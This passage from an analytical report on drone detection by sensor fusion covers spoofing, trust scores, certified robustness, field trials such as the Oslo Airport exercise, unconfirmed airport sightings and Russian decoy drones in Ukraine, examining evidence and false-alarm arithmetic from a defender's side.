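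The benefit of evidential outputs didn't extend to the other two sets of recordings. On thermal video, they slightly reduced tracking accuracy, from 0.572 to 0.562, and the number of empty frames in which the system reported a drone rose from 80 to 290. On paired visible and thermal video, the original network scored 64 out of 100 for tracking on the visible stream. Evidential outputs scored 56 with averaging and 57 with Dempster-Shafer fusion.

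Suttorp and colleagues tested conflict discounting on a visible-light and a thermal camera. Combining the two raised the overall accuracy measure to 0.670, from 0.598 and 0.604 for the cameras alone. Discounting contributed nothing to this gain and gave the same results as averaging, because the measured conflict, which can range from 0 to 1, never exceeded about one ten-millionth.

This lack of conflict arose because the drone was visible in at least 94% of the frames and the cameras agreed when both detected something. In the 16% to 22% of frames where only one camera detected the drone, the software treated the other's missing detection as a lack of information, which produces no conflict.

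Treating no detection as ignorance leads to more false alarms. The fused system wrongly reported a drone in 31% of the frames without one, compared with 11% for the thermal camera and 6% for the visible-light camera. Suttorp and colleagues suggest counting a weak detection as partial evidence against a drone, while still treating no detection as ignorance. This would create some conflict for the discounting to act on, but they haven't tested the idea.

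### Degraded data and deceptive data

Noise usually leaves a sensor with little evidence, while a successful deception can produce much false evidence. Suppose a camera produces 8 units of evidence for a drone and a noisy radar produces 1 unit against. Averaging across the two sensors gives 4 units for and 0.5 against. By the formula for evidential outputs, the belief that a drone is present is then 0.62, and the belief that none is present is 0.08.

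If an attacker deceives the radar into supplying 30 units against a drone, the averages become 4 and 15, and the beliefs 0.19 and 0.71. The rule that correctly ignored the noisy radar now gives the deceived radar the most influence. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines with sensors, warns that attackers may exploit this kind of arbitration by altering one sensor's data while keeping the rest plausible.

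A network might recognise some crafted inputs as unfamiliar and assign them little evidence. Neither Golovchits and colleagues nor Suttorp and colleagues tested this, because their data contained no spoofed echoes, decoys or adversarial patterns. Their results show that the more elaborate rules bring little benefit in ordinary use, but not whether conflict discounting is useless against deception or whether averaging is safe. Installing the more elaborate rules is therefore harder to justify without a test against real deception.

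*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes combining reliability estimates, checks between sensors, and a switch to the remaining sensor when one fails. Since a disagreement alone may not show which sensor is wrong, the system needs information about what each sensor should have detected.

### Checking a radar track step by step

Suppose a radar reports a quadcopter 200 metres away on a clear, calm evening. The thermal camera shows nothing at that position, and the microphone picks up no propeller noise. The track's speed has also jumped from 12 to 40 metres per second within one second.

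The software first calculates what each sensor should observe if the drone is real:

- **Heat:** A thermal camera with a ten-degree view and 640 pixels across would show a 30-centimetre drone as five or six pixels wide. Its warmth should stand out against the clear sky.
- **Sound:** At 200 metres in calm air, the microphone would probably pick up the propellers. The sound takes 0.6 seconds to arrive, during which a drone flying at 12 metres a second covers 7 metres. The software therefore has to compare the sound with an earlier position.
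- **Motion:** The jump in speed requires an acceleration of 28 metres per second squared, almost three times that of gravity. An ordinary camera drone cannot do this.

The software then weighs each result by how likely it would be for a real drone and for a false track. The probabilities below are assumed for this example.

| Result | Probability if the drone is real | Probability if the track is false | Ratio |
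|---|---|---|---|
| No heat | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| No sound | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Implausible jump in speed | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

If the three results are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.0013. A track that had a 50% probability of being real before the check now has a 0.13% probability.

A real drone 1,500 metres away in fog could produce the same three results. If the thermal camera has a 0.95 probability of missing it, the lack of heat has a ratio of 0.97. The drone is beyond the microphone's range, so the lack of sound has a ratio of 1. If clock errors make 20% of real tracks show an impossible speed, the ratio for motion rises to 0.4. The probability that the drone is real is then 28%. Software that still used the ratios for a clear evening at 200 metres would dismiss the drone.

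Clock errors are a realistic cause of impossible speeds. A drone that flies 12 metres in one second appears to move at 40 metres a second if the recorded times are only 0.3 seconds apart. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) deals with the same problem in the positions that aircraft broadcast. A clock error changes an aircraft's apparent speed but leaves its reported position on the flight path, so when the speed looks impossible, the software tests whether the position departs from the path formed by neighbouring reports and from the report just before it.

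Other real drones would fail the check too. A racing drone can accelerate much harder than a camera drone. A fixed-wing drone that glides with its motor off makes little noise, and a drone in front of a warm building may barely show on a thermal camera. In the hardest recordings with such backgrounds, Suttorp and colleagues' fused system reached an accuracy of only 0.46, hardly better than the 0.40 and 0.41 of the separate cameras.

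A false radar range is especially dangerous. If an attacker makes the radar report a real drone 500 metres beyond its true position, the other sensors may find nothing there. If the software then deletes the track, it helps to hide the drone. A failed check should therefore prompt a wider search or an alert, and the track should stay on the screen until there is positive evidence that nothing is there.

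### A check that uses walls

In *Physical Sensing Verification for Cognitive ISAC against UAV Spoofing via Digital Twins*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) simulated a more cautious check for mobile-phone base stations that also serve as radars. The simulated attacker places a repeater on the line between the base station and the false drone's position. The repeater returns a delayed copy of the signal, so the direct echo has the direction and distance expected from a drone at that position. Echoes from nearby buildings can expose the repeater, although varying the beam along that line cannot.

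Some of the signal bounces off walls on its way back. Using a three-dimensional model of the street, the software predicts the direction of a real drone's wall echo. If a wall runs 15 metres to one side, a drone 60 metres away produces a wall echo 26.6 degrees off the direct line. A repeater 30 metres away produces one at 45 degrees, whatever delay it adds. The software labels a target "supported" if the predicted echo is present and "unresolved" if not. It never declares an attack or treats a missing echo as proof that a drone is false.

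The team registered its main test and its pass mark in advance. In that test, the base station sent an extra signal towards the wall. This confirmed 99.8% of real targets but also accepted 5.3% of false ones, just above the limit of 5%. All these errors came from 7 of the 24 test streets, where the real and false wall echoes arrived too close together in time to separate reliably. Only one of the 12 streets used to set the threshold had this problem, so the threshold had almost no safety margin.

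A version that sent no extra signal worked better. It looked for the wall echo in data the base station already had, and on the same 24 streets it accepted every real target and no false ones. However, the team designed this version after seeing the first results. It also became unreliable when the repeater was close to the false position, accepting 56% of false targets when the two were 10 metres apart, 12% at 15 metres and none at 20 metres.

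In one variation, the simulated drone reflected four times as much power along the wall path as the software expected. The main version then rejected every real target because the wall echo exceeded the upper limit on its strength. Removing that limit restored all the real targets without letting in more false ones. Such a mismatch could easily occur in practice, because a drone's radar cross-section varies with the angle of view.

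The simulated drone was also easier to detect than most real ones. It hovered at the height of the base station and had a radar cross-section of 1 square metre, 50 times that of a common quadcopter. The street had two plain walls, and its model contained only small errors. A new building or a missing wall would be a harder test.

### Trust scores that build up over time

Checks at a single moment ignore a sensor's record. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, keep a trust score for each sensor platform and each tracked object. In simplified form, the score is

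$$\text{trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ counts the observations that agree with those of other trusted platforms and $\beta$ counts contradictions. Both start at 1 in this example. Contradictions count for more than agreements, so trust builds slowly and falls fast. After 18 agreements, the score is 19/20, or 0.95. If each contradiction counts five times, three of them reduce it to 19/35, or 0.54. The fusion software then gives the platform's measurements less influence.

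Older observations must also count for less in the score. Without this discounting, if a radar agreed with the other sensors once a second for a day and then contradicted them for two minutes, its score would still be above 0.99 at the end of the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore let the counts drift back towards their starting values. If they drift by 5% a second, the score never rises above about 0.95, and three contradictions reduce it to 0.54 even after a day of agreement.

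The software also has to account for what each platform could see, so that it does not penalise a sensor for missing an object behind a building. Hallyburton and Pajic estimate each platform's visible area from its lidar data and update the estimate continuously.

The method was tested in simulated street intersections, not on drone detection. Four platforms, some on vehicles and some fixed, tracked objects with lidar. When one platform reported false objects, the trust scores removed 94% of the error that the attack had added to the combined picture. With two of the four platforms compromised, the scores reduced the error by an average of 76%. In another case, one platform failed to report two real objects. The combined picture was barely affected because the other platforms still detected them, but the software quickly identified the faulty platform.

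The result with two compromised platforms seems to contradict the theory that a majority must be honest. This is probably because the two did not coordinate, so each false object had little support from the other platforms. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to identify. They also list two weaknesses: forged information about what a sensor can see, and sparse coverage, because no other platform can check an object that only one observes.

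Sparse coverage is normal in drone detection. At 1,500 metres, a radar may be the only sensor that can detect a small drone, so its readings can't be checked against another sensor's until the drone comes closer. An attacker could also lower the system's trust in a working radar by repeatedly spoofing it before the real flight, so that the system gives it little weight when the drone arrives. When trust in a sensor is low, the operator should therefore inspect it and arrange other coverage, as well as reduce its influence.

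### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that no alteration within a defined limit can change a model's answer to a particular input, but that answer may still be wrong.

*SAGG* (2026) derives a simple certificate for networks that process each sensor separately and add up the results. Let $m$ be the margin by which the score for the chosen answer exceeds the next best. Let $L_v$ be the most that a change of one unit in the data from sensor $v$ can change any score. An alteration of size $r$ can lower the winning score by $L_v r$ and raise another by the same amount. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

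$$r<\frac{m}{2L_v}.$$

With a margin of 1.2, the guarantee holds for changes of up to 0.2 units for a camera with $L_v=3$ and up to 1.2 units for a radar with $L_v=0.5$. The camera's limit is in units of pixel brightness and the radar's is in units of radar signal, so the sixfold difference doesn't measure their relative security. The certificate also assumes that the attacker alters only one sensor's data.

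*MMCert* (2024), presented as the first certified defence for models with several types of input, uses voting instead. The software runs the model many times, each time on a random part of each input, and takes the most common answer. For the camera alone, suppose each random part contains 100 of 10,000 pixels. If an attacker alters 20 pixels, about 82% of the parts contain none of them, so the attack can change at most 18% of the votes. If 80% of the votes were originally for "drone", at least 62% still are, which is a majority. With 100 altered pixels, the attack could change 63% of the votes, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

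This method is poorly suited to small drones. A drone that covers 36 pixels would be completely absent from about 70% of the selections, so the model could hardly detect it even without an attack. Larger selections would help the model but weaken the guarantee. The tests in *MMCert* were on finding roads in images and recognising emotions, where the relevant information fills much more of the input.

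*COMMIT* (2024) certifies camera-lidar systems against physical changes such as rotation. It reports that fusion improved certified robustness to rotation by 53% compared with single-sensor models. Such a guarantee could be useful for detecting drones that tilt and turn, but a drone's appearance can also change in many other ways.

None of these certificates covers the main forms of radar deception and decoys. Replacing an empty patch of sky with a recorded drone echo changes the data far more than the slight alterations the certificates are meant for. A decoy doesn't alter the data, since the sensors correctly measure a real object. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds that certifying the complete fusion process remains difficult even for the language models it surveys, and that certificates are better suited to the individual parts.

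Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer a certificate based on the geometry of the street instead of the size of an alteration. A repeater with one antenna could try to imitate the missing wall echo, but it would also send a signal along the direct line, where a real drone would produce no extra echo. Under stated conditions, the certificate covers every signal that such a repeater could send from a given position, including one that changes during the attack.

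The guarantee held on only 3 of the 24 test streets, and on 3 of 24 new ones. On the other streets, the extra echo might blend into the direct one. Doubling the bandwidth raised the number to 11 of the original 24, because it let the radar separate echoes that arrive closer together. A defender cannot yet rely on the guarantee at a real site, since it applies only to known repeater positions and does not cover repeaters with several antennas or several repeaters working together.

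### Human confirmation and a simulation that assumes its result

Automated checks leave some cases unresolved, and many designs pass these to a person. *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen and Chu, 2023) proposes this for aircraft that search for targets on the ground. The system combines a visible-light camera, an infrared sensor and an imaging radar, and weights each according to temperature, rain and cloud. If the combined probability of a target reaches 45%, a person examines the images.

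In ten simulated trials, Chen and Chu represented an attack by drawing each sensor's success rate at random, and counted the target as found if the rate was at least 45%. The camera found the target in 5 trials, the infrared sensor in 6, the radar in 8 and the combined system in 9. Chen and Chu conclude that the method improves detection under attack, but they didn't run an attack on any detection model.

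The combined system's advantage comes almost entirely from that procedure. The paper gives the range of success rates as 30% to 60% in one place and as 40% to 60%, before tiny weather adjustments, in another. The listed results fit the second range. A single number drawn uniformly between 40 and 60 exceeds 45 in 75% of cases. The average of three such numbers does so in 93%, because high and low values partly cancel out. Averaging should therefore "find" the target about nine times in ten, whether or not fusion offers any protection.

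A threshold of 55% would reverse the conclusion and make fusion look worse than a single sensor in the same simulation. A single number exceeds 55 in 25% of cases, but the average of three does so in only 7%.

Treating a success rate above the threshold as a successful detection is also a mistake. In one trial, the three sensors' success rates were 41%, 39% and 55%, with a weighted average of 45.6%. The simulation counted this as a successful detection, although a system with that success rate would miss the target more than half the time. If the sensors failed independently and one detection were enough, the chance of finding the target would be 84%. The simulation didn't test whether attacks make the sensors fail together.

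Every trial also contained a target, so the simulation couldn't measure false alarms. A system that always reported a target would have scored ten out of ten. Chen and Chu assumed that the person's confirmation works as well as possible and didn't have anyone look at an image.

Human confirmation can help, since a person may recognise a strange pattern on a drone or notice that a camera is pointing at empty sky, but it mainly removes false alarms. If the software passes on 60% of drones and the operator correctly confirms 95% of those, the complete system detects 57%. To recover missed drones, the software must also show the operator detections that fall just below its threshold and cases where the sensors strongly disagree.

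Operators also need to know which alerts are doubtful. Golovchits and colleagues used paired visible and thermal video to test whether evidential uncertainty could help identify them. They compared correct detections with false ones, using only detections confident enough for the system to report. The false detection had the higher uncertainty 82% of the time, while the detector's ordinary score ranked the two correctly 87% of the time. Showing operators the uncertainty would therefore have warned them of false alerts no better than showing them the ordinary score.

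### Testing against an attacker who adapts

*SpoofTrackBench* (2025) provides a starting point for testing resistance to deception by adding false detections to recordings from a real drone radar. Some drift away from a true track, some appear where there is no aircraft, and others mirror a true track across an axis. Each is labeled, so developers can measure how often a tracker accepts false detections and whether it loses the real drone as a result. But the benchmark inserts the detections after the radar has processed its signals, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could produce them over the air. Its fixed patterns are also easier to learn than the tactics of an attacker who keeps changing them.

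The test must include real drones in poor conditions and periods with no drone, because a defence can eliminate one kind of error by making the other worse. Developers should set the thresholds before the final test and keep whole flights and locations separate from the training data. Thousands of frames from one flight are no substitute for many flights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang found no false acceptances on 24 streets with one version of their check, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 11.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent trials without a false acceptance.

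Even 300 trials would only cover attacks like those tested. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. The attacker would try to make a working sensor look broken to defeat a sensor gate, and would build up trust before the attack or undermine a good sensor to defeat a trust score. If the defence used a consistency check, the attacker would look for conditions in which the other sensors cannot detect a real drone. Testers should therefore let an attacker try repeatedly against a copy of the finished defence, within realistic limits on equipment, distance and timing, and then repeat the most effective attacks in the field.

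In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's work, a repeater with fixed settings rarely defeated the version of their check that sends an extra signal. But they calculate that a repeater that changes its settings between the first signal and the extra one would defeat it. The version without an extra signal isn't vulnerable to this attack, but its guarantee covers only a few streets.

Testers should also report how much knowledge and how many attempts the attacker needed. A defence that fails on the first attempt by anyone who has read the manual is of little use, but one that fails only after hundreds of attempts at the protected site may be good enough if the operator would notice them.

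## Field trials and civilian deployments

No published field trial appears to have tested a fused drone detection system against an attacker who adapts. Researchers, police forces and NATO have tested such systems outdoors, mostly against ordinary drones, and airports have had to respond to sightings that nobody could confirm. This evidence shows how well detection works in rain, among birds and at real distances when nobody is trying to deceive it.

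### Radar and radio receivers over a test field

Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*, flew a six-rotor drone over an outdoor test site and tracked it with two kinds of sensor. Radio receivers on four towers estimated the drone's horizontal position about every four seconds by comparing when its signal reached each tower. A commercial Ku-band radar (about 16 gigahertz) measured the drone's position in three dimensions four times a second. A precise satellite positioning receiver on the drone recorded its true path.

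The team combined the measurements with a Kalman filter. They discarded radar positions beyond 800 metres, where the radar became unreliable, and any measurement too far from the filter's prediction.

| Data | Mean error | Largest error | Share of flight covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, unfiltered | 471.8 m | 4,831.6 m | 95% |
| Radar, unfiltered | 26.2 m | 195.6 m | 100% |
| Radio, filtered | 25.8 m | 113.9 m | 58% |
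| Radar, filtered | 21.0 m | 97.2 m | 77% |
| Combined track | 21.9 m | 109.1 m | 100% |

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fusion mainly extends coverage and removes large errors. The unfiltered radar already covered the whole flight, however, which makes the gain in coverage less impressive. Compared with that radar, the combined track had a 16% lower mean error and a 44% lower maximum error. The team set the filter's weights using errors measured in the same experiment, so results might be worse on a new flight.

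The drone was fairly easy to detect. It transmitted throughout the flight, and without that signal the system would have had only the radar. The drone's average radar cross-section was 0.12 square metres, six times that of a common quadcopter. Detection range scales with the fourth root of the cross-section, so the same radar would detect the quadcopter at only about 64% of the distance. The drone's measured cross-section also varied 83-fold during the flight, enough to change the detection range by a factor of three.

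The experiment included no deception, but the filter rejected 81 of the 206 radio positions and would probably reject an isolated false position in the same way. A slow drift would be more dangerous. The radar supplied about 15 measurements for every radio position, so if an attacker gradually pulled the radar track away from the drone, the filter might reject the correct radio positions as errors.

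### An exercise at a working airport

INTERPOL (2022) published scores from an exercise it held with the Norwegian police at Oslo Airport in September 2021. They tested 17 counter-drone systems over three days while more than 2,000 aircraft took off and landed. Separate rounds covered passive systems, which mainly detect radio signals, then radars, then systems with several sensors.

The organisers gave 50 points for detecting the drone, 50 for locating it to within 100 metres, and fewer for details such as its speed. They deducted points for slow detection, lost tracks and false alarms. Passive systems averaged 253 points and multi-sensor systems 249. The published average for radars is 223, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, since the listed total of 3,348 points over 11 flights gives 304.

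Combining sensors brought no visible advantage in the overall score. However, the rounds used different drones in different weather, and the scoring rewarded a detailed display more than it penalized false alarms. A system gained ten points for naming the drone's manufacturer and lost only three for each false alarm. The multi-sensor average also excluded a flight in which the best-scoring system failed to detect the drone.

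The records of individual flights are more informative. Some contain copying errors, but the figures are consistent for five of the seven multi-sensor systems. Those five detected the drone on 14 of 15 flights but located it to within 100 metres on only two. The median time from the start of the test to detection was 45 seconds, though one system that combined radio, radar and a camera took 273 seconds.

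The consistent records also allow a rough comparison of false alarms:

| Round | False alarms | Total flight time | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (three systems) | 25 | 57 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Passive (seven systems) | 19 | 159 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Multi-sensor (five systems) | 11 | 113 minutes | 10 minutes |

Multi-sensor systems raised far fewer false alarms than radars, but only slightly fewer than passive systems. The improvement may therefore come more from the radio receivers than from fusion. The counts are small and come from different products, and one system on one flight produced 11 of the passive systems' 19 false alarms.

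The exercise used no decoys or spoofing. The drones were unmodified commercial models, mostly from a manufacturer whose radio signals are in every detector's library. INTERPOL acknowledges that custom-built or modified drones might have produced different results. The equipment's manufacturers also had their own trained staff operate it, whereas an airport would normally rely on its own employees or the police.

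### Common test methods and what stays secret

The European project COURAGEOUS developed a common test method so that buyers could compare drone detection systems fairly. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), published by the European standards body CEN, sets out the procedure. A "red team" flies drones along scripted routes while satellite trackers record their true positions. Synchronised clocks let testers compare those positions with the system's tracks, and other instruments record weather, noise and radio traffic. The method also provides for tests with birds, flown by a falconer if necessary, and for periods with no intruding drone.

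*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), an overview of the project, explains that the method measures correct and false detections by their duration. This prevents a system from getting full credit for a single brief detection. But it also gives little weight to short false alarms, such as a ten-second false target in an hour-long test, although ten seconds may be enough to make an airport stop traffic.

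The COURAGEOUS method takes some account of deception. CEN warns that someone could alter the model information in a drone's transmissions to fool a detector that reads it, and lists bird-like machines among possible drone designs. But the sample test script specifies only the drone, altitude, speed, flight mode and route, with no entry for a decoy, a false radar echo or a forged broadcast.

The project withholds performance data because the systems protect critical sites. Its Belgian trial, which simulated protecting a sea border, did not rank the products either (Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber, 2024, *COURAGEOUS*). Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to look up a system's weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether fusion helped.

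NATO's exercises are larger and focus on whether equipment from different makers works together. NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) describes a two-week event in the Netherlands in May 2026, with 40 companies and more than 60 systems. The agency assessed track stability, identification and the exchange of data between sensors and command software, but its announcement gives no results. Sharing data helps defenders compare sensors, but it can also spread a false track to every command post. An exercise would have to introduce false tracks deliberately to measure that risk.

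Participants in a NATO experiment in Finland in June 2026 worked amid real spoofing and jamming, which the organisers treated as part of the test, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify which signals were affected, though interference with satellite navigation seems more likely than false radar echoes. NATO published no figures on how the systems performed.

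### Sightings that nobody could confirm

Many civilian drone alarms come from people rather than sensors. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* reports that COURAGEOUS researchers reviewed more than 200 incidents in Europe and found signs of a working detection system in only 5% of them. Without sensor data, investigators have little to examine except witness statements and perhaps a video of distant lights.

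The closure of Copenhagen Airport on 22 September 2025 shows how hard such a case is to settle. The next day, police attributed the incident to "a capable operator" (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say*, 2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025).

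After a nine-month investigation, Danish police said in June 2026 that they had found no proof that the objects at Copenhagen Airport were drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). They could not rule drones out either, and they regretted their earlier wording (Poulsen, 2026, *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn*).

In *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), the trade site sUAS News describes the first witness, an airport worker who reported two objects with bright white lights. She said one was about 1.5 metres across with a propeller at each corner. Within minutes, the airspace was closed to everything except emergency landings. The worker later told investigators that she had never seen a real drone, which makes a mistake plausible but doesn't prove one.

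More reports of drones in Denmark followed two days later, at airports in Esbjerg, Sønderborg and Skrydstrup. Police examined videos and interviewed witnesses. According to Ritzau's *Politi efter mulige dronehændelser* (2026), they quickly concluded that some of the reported objects were very probably not drones, and they found no evidence of illegal flights with security implications in the other cases.

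Suspected drone sightings continued to interrupt flights in 2026. Hamburg Airport stopped take-offs and landings for about 15 minutes one evening in August after a suspected sighting, but the object may have been a hot-air balloon, according to the aviation site aero.de's *Drohnen-Fehlalarm am Flughafen Hamburg?* (2026). In September, Reagan National Airport in Washington briefly paused flights after pilots of two aircraft reported a drone, as ABC News describes in *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026). Two reports are better evidence than one, but both pilots could have mistaken the same light for a drone.

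An unproven sighting may still have been a real drone. A small drone can leave before anyone records it, and a lack of evidence means little if no suitable sensor covered the area. Stored radar data, thermal video and radio recordings would make these cases easier to resolve. They would also help against deliberate hoaxes, since someone who wants to close an airport may only need to convince a witness, without deceiving any sensor.

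### Why most alarms can be false

Installing sensors creates another problem, false alarms, because birds vastly outnumber drones at most sites. In a hypothetical example, a radar tracks 10,000 birds a day and misclassifies 1% of them, or 100, as drones. One real drone also appears each day, and the radar detects it with probability 0.95.

The radar raises 100 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. If the airport stopped traffic for 15 minutes after each alarm, as Hamburg did, the false alarms alone would require 25 hours of closure a day.

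Now add a second sensor with the same error rates and require both to report a drone. If their errors are independent, both misclassify the same bird with probability 0.01 × 0.01, which leaves one false alarm a day. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{D\,p_d^{\,2}}{D\,p_d^{\,2}+B\,p_f^{\,2}+A}=\frac{0.9025}{0.9025+1+0}\approx 47\%.$$

Here $D$ is the number of drones a day, $B$ is the number of birds, and $p_d$ and $p_f$ are each sensor's detection and false-alarm probabilities. $A$ is the number of extra false alarms an attacker causes by deceiving both sensors, and is zero for now. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the chance of missing a real drone from 5% to almost 10%.

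| Situation | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 | 47% |
| Two sensors, 10% of birds that fool one also fool the other | 10 | 8% |
| Two independent sensors, attacker triggers both 20 times | 21 | 4% |
| Two independent sensors, attacker triggers both 94 times | 95 | 0.9% |

The second sensor's benefit depends heavily on the two sensors making errors independently. If one in ten of the birds that fool the radar also fools the camera, false alarms rise tenfold without any attack. An attacker who can trigger both sensors, for example with a convincing decoy, can cancel the benefit completely. Twenty such alarms would mean five hours of closure, so an attacker could do serious harm long before causing 94 alarms.

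The share of alarms that are real depends just as much on the number of real drones. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Norwegian police detected 125 drone flights around Oslo Airport in one July, or about four a day. Only two of the flights were approved. With four drones in the example and no attacker, 4% of the alarms would be real with one sensor and 78% with two. The same system could therefore work well at a busy site and seem useless at a quiet one.

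Buyers also need to check what a "false-alarm rate" means. In the example, 1% is the share of birds that cause an alarm. CEN defines the rate as the share of alarms that are false, which is 99% for the same single sensor.

### Manufacturers' claims

Detection rates are equally easy to misread. Geert De Cubber, whose unit at Belgium's Royal Military Academy organised the Belgian COURAGEOUS trial, said that several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones. He said such figures were "worthless" without a standard test, as Savage (2023) reported for the defence publication Janes.

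Independent results support the criticism. The short-range radar in the Department of Homeland Security test located the drone at least once in 65% of flights but classified or identified it correctly in only 15% of cases. A manufacturer could quote either number as the radar's performance. In Oslo, the five multi-sensor systems with consistent records detected the drone on 93% of flights but located it accurately on only 13%.

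Companies also choose which results to publicise. After the Oslo exercise, D-Fend Solutions announced that its product had detected, identified and accurately located several drones, taken control of one and landed it safely (sUAS News, *D-Fend Solutions, take control of drone*, 2021). INTERPOL published its scores under code names, so readers cannot readily compare the announcement with the company's results. The claim may be true, but one successful landing doesn't show how many drones a system misses.

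In Autonomy Global's *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (2026), a software company reports that NATO certified its command platform for exchanging data with dozens of other systems. This exchange is useful for fusion, but the certification doesn't measure whether the shared tracks are correct, so it isn't proof of good detection.

Vivien Croes, technology chief of the Dutch manufacturer Robin Radar, argues that camouflage and quiet motors cannot defeat radar because any object with mass has a radar cross-section (van der Ceelen, 2026, *Robin Radar plays a cat-and-mouse game with smarter drones*). The strength of the echo depends more on shape, size and material than on mass, but Croes is right that a designer cannot reduce it to zero. A drone can still escape if its echo is too weak to detect at a useful distance or if the classifier labels it a bird.

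Croes also says the company's neural network can distinguish propellers from flapping wings, and that engineers can retrain it remotely as new drones appear. Both claims are plausible, and rapid updates would help against new designs. But the article gives no error rates, and a network trained to recognise propellers could still accept a decoy that has real ones.

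## Decoy drones observed in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the largest body of observations on decoys flown against defenders who have to react to them. Since 2024, Russia has mixed decoys with its main long-range attack drone, the Iranian-designed Shahed, which it builds as the Geran. These propeller-driven aircraft are much larger than the quadcopters used in most trials, and armies defend against them with missiles, guns, jamming and interceptor drones. As at an airport, the operator's basic problem is deciding what response a track justifies.

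### Gerbera and Parodiya

Russia's two main decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, are cheap propeller aircraft. According to Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, the Gerbera is a cheaper and less deadly equivalent of the Shahed, meant to overload air defences (Hodunova, 2024). Ukrainian News put the cost of the Gerbera's electronics at no more than $200. The Parodiya is better made and carries a passive reflector that makes it look like the much larger Shahed on radar.

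Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so an echo 16 times as strong can be detected at twice the distance. A decoy of this kind may therefore appear on the operator's screen before the attack drones do. Comparing positions or looking for propellers won't expose it, because it is a real aircraft with a propeller.

A decoy works if the defenders fire at it or spend time on it while an attack drone flies past. It may help Russia even if the defenders only switch on a radar. Kyiv Post described a Russian video from July 2024 that presented one version of the Gerbera as a decoy for attracting and locating Ukrainian radars.

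### Counting the decoys

Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 drone launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. That leaves 2,066 decoys, or 40%. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, put the share at 38% in its monthly monitor of the air war, a difference of about 116 drones, or fewer than four a night.

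Rounding could explain that difference. According to Anokhin, official Ukrainian sources began publishing approximate numbers of strike drones only on 8 September 2025. The numbers for the largest attacks in December are 300, 270, 400 and 300, which look like estimates. Both analyses rely on the same official data, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the data are right.

Figures for earlier months are even weaker. Anokhin's estimates for January to August 2025 all assume that 59% of the drones were strike drones, so they can't show whether that share changed. It may well have changed, since Ukrainian News reported that about half of the drones launched in late 2024 were false targets.

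The Ukrainian Air Force cannot examine the wreckage of every drone, so it infers the type of many drones from their radar tracks and what happened afterwards. In the winter of 2024–25, its daily reports listed many decoys as having disappeared from radar without causing damage. Some of these could have been attack drones that failed. If Russia ever used transmitters to create phantom tracks, those tracks would disappear in the same way, and the Air Force might count them as decoys.

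The classification of the Gerbera also varies between reports. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) gives 5,059 drones for February 2026, about 63% of them Shahed-type and most of the rest Gerbera decoys. *Vol. XV* gives 6,462 drones for the following month, of which 63% were "Shahed or Gerbera" and the rest decoys, so the 63% now includes the Gerbera. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts Gerberas and Parodiyas together at 35% to 40% of large attacks in 2026.

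The main official totals for autumn 2026 do not show what share of the drones were decoys. According to bne IntelliNews' *Missile War Monitor*, Ukraine's Air Force reported 166 attack drones for the night of 7 September, more than half of them jet-powered, and mentioned Gerberas and Parodiyas without saying how many. In Ukrinform's *У Повітряних силах розповіли, скільки «Бандеролей» і реактивних дронів запустили росіяни*, Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat gave October totals of 4,740 "ordinary" drones, which include Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas, and more than 4,000 jet-powered ones.

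The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a second official total of 6,473 drones, all of Shahed types. If that total excludes decoys, a rough estimate of their number is the difference between the two totals, about 2,270 drones or 26% of the Air Force's total.

The interception figures support this reading. The military says it destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 drones, including 66% of the jet-powered ones and 89% of the conventional ones. If $J$ is the number of jets, then

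$$0.66J+0.89(6473-J)=4859,$$

which gives about 3,900 jets. This is close to the Air Force's figure, so almost the whole gap lies among the propeller drones, where the decoys are. Nearly half of the propeller drones would then have been decoys. No official has confirmed this, however, and the two totals may also cover different areas or times of day.

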